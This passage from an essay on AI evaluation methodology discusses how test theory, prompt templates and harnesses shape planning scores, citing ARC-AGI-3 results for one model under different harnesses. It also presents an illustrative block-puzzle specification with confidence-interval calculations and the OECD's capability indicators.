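Most evaluators report an average score. This implies classical test theory, which treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus a random error ε:

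φ = θ + ε.

If the errors average zero and don't depend on ability, more questions bring the average closer to the true score. Jo and Wilson object that an AI system's errors also depend systematically on how the evaluator runs the test. For question *i*, they suggest

φᵢ = θᵢ + *s*(*x*ᵢ) + *r*(*h*) + *g*(*c*) + … + εᵢ,

where *s* is the effect of the wording *x*ᵢ, *r* is the effect of settings *h* such as randomness, and *g* is the effect of the context *c*, such as earlier instructions. Suppose one prompt template raises a model's success on block puzzles four points above its average across all reasonable templates. An evaluator who uses only that template will get a score about four points too high, and adding another 2,000 puzzles won't correct it. Using many templates helps, but only if their effects cancel out, which nobody can fully check because the range of natural wordings is unknown.

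The theory also affects which skill evaluators blame for a failure. Jo and Wilson tested seven open language models on eight tasks, including recommending films and recognising sarcasm, and analysed the same answers in several ways. In one analysis, weak social reasoning was the only possible explanation for poor film recommendations. Another added world knowledge as a separate skill and produced markedly higher estimates of social reasoning. Similarly, only one of the two readings of the disguised block puzzles assumes that they test a second skill.

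Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card, on which evaluators state what a higher score means, how the tasks relate to underlying skills, and which sources of variation they model, average over or hold fixed. Evaluators also state whether their conclusions would hold under another plausible theory. One objection is that benchmarks are quick tools for engineers, who need only a rough sign that a change has helped. Jo and Wilson reply that even a rough sign depends on assumptions about which differences are noise, and that people often reuse the scores to make larger claims.

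The reply is convincing, but the card isn't enough to define planning. An evaluator could complete every entry and report a precise ability estimate from puzzles that the table-first recipe solves. That estimate would measure the ability to solve those puzzles, but the evaluator would still need the systematised concept to judge whether that ability is planning.

### Naming the system

The effect of the software around a model can be much larger than four points. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize foundation reported scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent for the same model on the same day. The foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. A player must explore each game, build a model that predicts what will happen, identify the goal and reach it. ARC Prize defines planning as finding a path from the current state to the goal and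 correcting it as new information appears.

The lower score came from the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

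| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores used different reasoning effort settings as well as different harnesses. With the same setting for both, the gap between harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Even with reasoning effort set to none, the adapter version scored 34 points more than the standard version at maximum effort.

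Leaving out the harness led to misleading comparisons. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives 38.3 per cent for Sol in OpenAI's own run, which preserved the model's reasoning much as the adapter does. That is nearly five times 7.8 per cent, but the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes only a threefold gain to the two settings. The two figures for Sol may therefore differ in something besides those settings, such as the set of games.

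Harding and Sharadin would treat the two Astra scores as results for one model under different background conditions. They take a language model to be its core function, which takes a list of tokens and gives a score to every possible next token. On this view, the higher result is better evidence of what Astra can do, and the lower one shows that the Standard harness doesn't bring it out. They admit that the boundary between a model and its background conditions is largely a convention, and suggest counting as part of the model whatever stays fixed in all evaluations of it. The adapter would then be part of Astra if every evaluation of Astra used it.

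Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind would instead count two systems and give each one score. They prefer to evaluate the whole system because companies often don't disclose how their products work, components may be hard to separate, and a model tested alone may perform differently from the product people use.

Both conventions are defensible if the evaluator says which one applies. Someone choosing a product needs results for the system they will use, while someone comparing models needs the same harness for all of them. A claim about the core model also requires showing that the harness didn't do the planning. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. ARC Prize says the adapter preserves Astra's own reasoning and doesn't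 add a solver, so the planning is probably Astra's own.

The case is less clear in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others for combat and the guards' patrols, and another to check its predictions against what it observed. A program did the searching, but Astra had designed it. ARC Prize sensibly describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

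Each of these scores combines exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning, so a model that forgets a rule it discovered earlier will do badly however well it plans. An evaluator could test how much the other abilities matter by giving the model the rules and goal of each game at the start. If that nearly closed the gap between the two harnesses, most of the gap would have come from discovering and remembering the rules.

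### An illustrative specification

The specification below illustrates the functional definition developed earlier by applying it to one claim, that a model plans in block puzzles with at least 90 per cent reliability. Another evaluator could reasonably choose different numbers.

| Entry | Illustrative specification |
|---|---|
| System | A named model, with its version and reasoning effort, in its developer's standard chat harness |
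| Task range | Puzzles with 6 to 10 blocks and shortest solutions of 6 to 12 moves, which a published program generates at random and words using 40 templates |
| Permitted tools and computation | No code, search programs or internet access; one attempt per puzzle, with up to 100,000 tokens of reasoning |
| Success condition | The model gives a complete, valid and shortest list of moves before any move takes place. Each trial is a pair of puzzles, an original and a changed version, and the model must solve both |
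| Goal and transition changes | In 100 pairs the target changes. In another 100 a new limit on the number of stacks makes a late move in the original solution illegal. In every pair, the change makes the original first move wrong |
| Shortcuts to exclude | Stored answers, by keeping the puzzles new and private; the table-first recipe, by requiring shortest solutions; familiar names, by using random strings in half the pairs. A network trained without look-ahead must score below 50 per cent |
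| Optional internal evidence | Changing the model's representation of a later arrangement changes its first move as predicted |
| Results that would refute the claim | 171 or fewer successes in 200 trials, if the model can copy lists of this length without error |

In the three-block puzzle from earlier, changing where the last block to move ends up can change the first move. C starts on A, and the target is A on B on C. The shortest solution starts by putting C on the table and ends by moving A. If the target is instead B on C on A, only A's place in the stack has changed, but the right first move is now to put B on C.

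A model must solve both puzzles in a pair, so if success on one is independent of success on the other, it has to solve about 95 per cent of single puzzles to succeed on 90 per cent of pairs. The copying check is necessary because the chance of an error also grows with each move a model writes. With the earlier 1 per cent chance of a slip in each move, a model would write two twelve-move lists without error only 79 per cent of the time.

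Some entries exclude systems that other definitions would accept, such as a reactive policy that chooses one move at a time. A person whose list of moves is one move too long has usually still planned, but would fail this test. An evaluator could allow longer solutions, but would then need another way to exclude the table-first recipe. The evaluator should also report results for random strings separately, because an average could hide a large drop.

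Internal evidence is optional because the claim is about behaviour. Harding and Sharadin allow success conditions to cover a model's internal states as well as its outputs, so an evaluator who prefers a mechanistic definition can require internal evidence.

Suppose the model succeeds in 184 of the 200 trials, or 92 per cent. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a success rate, is

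[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Here *p̂* is 0.92, *n* is 200, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The interval is (0.9296 ± 0.0388) / 1.0192, or 87.4 to 95.0 per cent. Although the observed rate is above 90 per cent, the interval includes values on both sides of 90, so the result neither establishes nor refutes a claim of at least 90 per cent reliability.

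With 200 trials, the lower limit of the interval reaches 90 per cent only with at least 189 successes, and the upper limit falls below 90 per cent with 171 or fewer. A result from 172 to 188 leaves the claim undecided. If a model continued to succeed in 92 per cent of trials, about 865 trials would be needed to establish the claim. Even then, the interval would account only for chance variation between trials, not for templates that happened to suit the model or puzzles unlike those in the stated range.

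### How purpose changes the specification

A specification for a risk threshold might be quite different. An evaluator worried that a system could plan a break-in to a computer network mainly needs to know what it can achieve with the best tools available to an attacker. Astra's adapter score would then be more relevant than its standard score, and an evaluator who banned code would miss part of the danger.

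The required reliability also changes. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful capabilities, a model's success in one situation may be enough to cause concern. If a system succeeds in 10 per cent of independent attempts and an attacker can try 20 times, the chance of at least one success is 88 per cent. A test that allows one attempt and requires 90 per cent reliability would miss this risk.

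Showing that a system is below such a threshold is harder than showing that it is above. A successful plan proves that the system can produce one, but a failure may just mean that the evaluator used the wrong harness. Evidence about mechanism can help, for example by showing that a model worked out a plan but did not act on it, as the chess network sometimes did.

Predicting behaviour in new conditions may sometimes also require evidence of mechanism. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) try to make such predictions from behaviour. They compare a capability to an athlete's high jump. Knowing that someone reliably clears two metres is more useful for predicting their next jump than knowing that they cleared 85 per cent of past bars of unknown height. The researchers use a language model to rate, from 0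 to 5, how much a test question demands of each of 18 cognitive capabilities. They then estimate the level of demand at which an AI system begins to fail.

Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems in this way and asked 410 employees which capabilities mattered most in their work. The scores show how well a system's strengths match a job, but not whether the system meets the job's minimum requirements. They recommend using the scores to choose what to try first, and then running a pilot.

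For block puzzles, an evaluator could similarly find the solution length at which a model starts to fail. This length would predict the model's success on other block puzzles well if length is what makes them difficult for the model. It might predict badly if the model relies on a pattern that a new rule removes. Evidence about how the model finds its solutions would help the evaluator identify that case in advance.

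Astra raises the same problem for world modelling. Its notes recorded the positions of objects, the rules of a game and the order of its next actions, and ARC Prize describes them as compact symbolic world models. Marcus (2026), who has long advocated such models, welcomed this in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. But he wrote that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and that he was less confident about what Astra can and can't do because he didn't know how it works. Altering a rule in Astra's notes, like altering a written step in a block puzzle, would show whether Astra uses the notes, but not how well it would build such models in a less orderly environment.

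### Planning in the OECD's indicators

Policy organisations have to describe many abilities in a form that governments can compare, so their definitions tend to be broader. The trial version of the OECD's AI Capability Indicators rates AI in nine domains, from level 1 to level 5. Planning has no scale of its own, but appears beside scheduling at level 1 of the problem-solving scale, as an example of work on precisely stated problems in structured domains.

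At level 2, a system can envision several possible states and the transitions between them, which is close to world modelling. At level 3, it can turn a problem described in everyday language into a structured one. At higher levels, it can also recognise problems in complex social situations and solve problems that nobody has clearly defined.

The scale therefore depends heavily on how much work it takes to formulate a problem. A block puzzle written in PDDL would fit level 1, while the same puzzle told as an everyday story would be closer to level 3, although the solution is the same. This suits a comparison with human work, where identifying the problem can be the hardest part. But the level descriptions don't cover how long a plan is or whether a system can adjust when its goal changes.

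The OECD rates classical planners at level 2 and calls them superhuman in well-defined domains such as logistics. It places language models at level 3 for handling everyday language but nearer level 1 for the kinds of problem they can solve, and describes them as brittle. The language model rating is old, since the chapter uses ChatGPT 4o as its example elsewhere. Corrêa and colleagues later found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more competition problems than a leading classical planner, which fits poorly with the rating.
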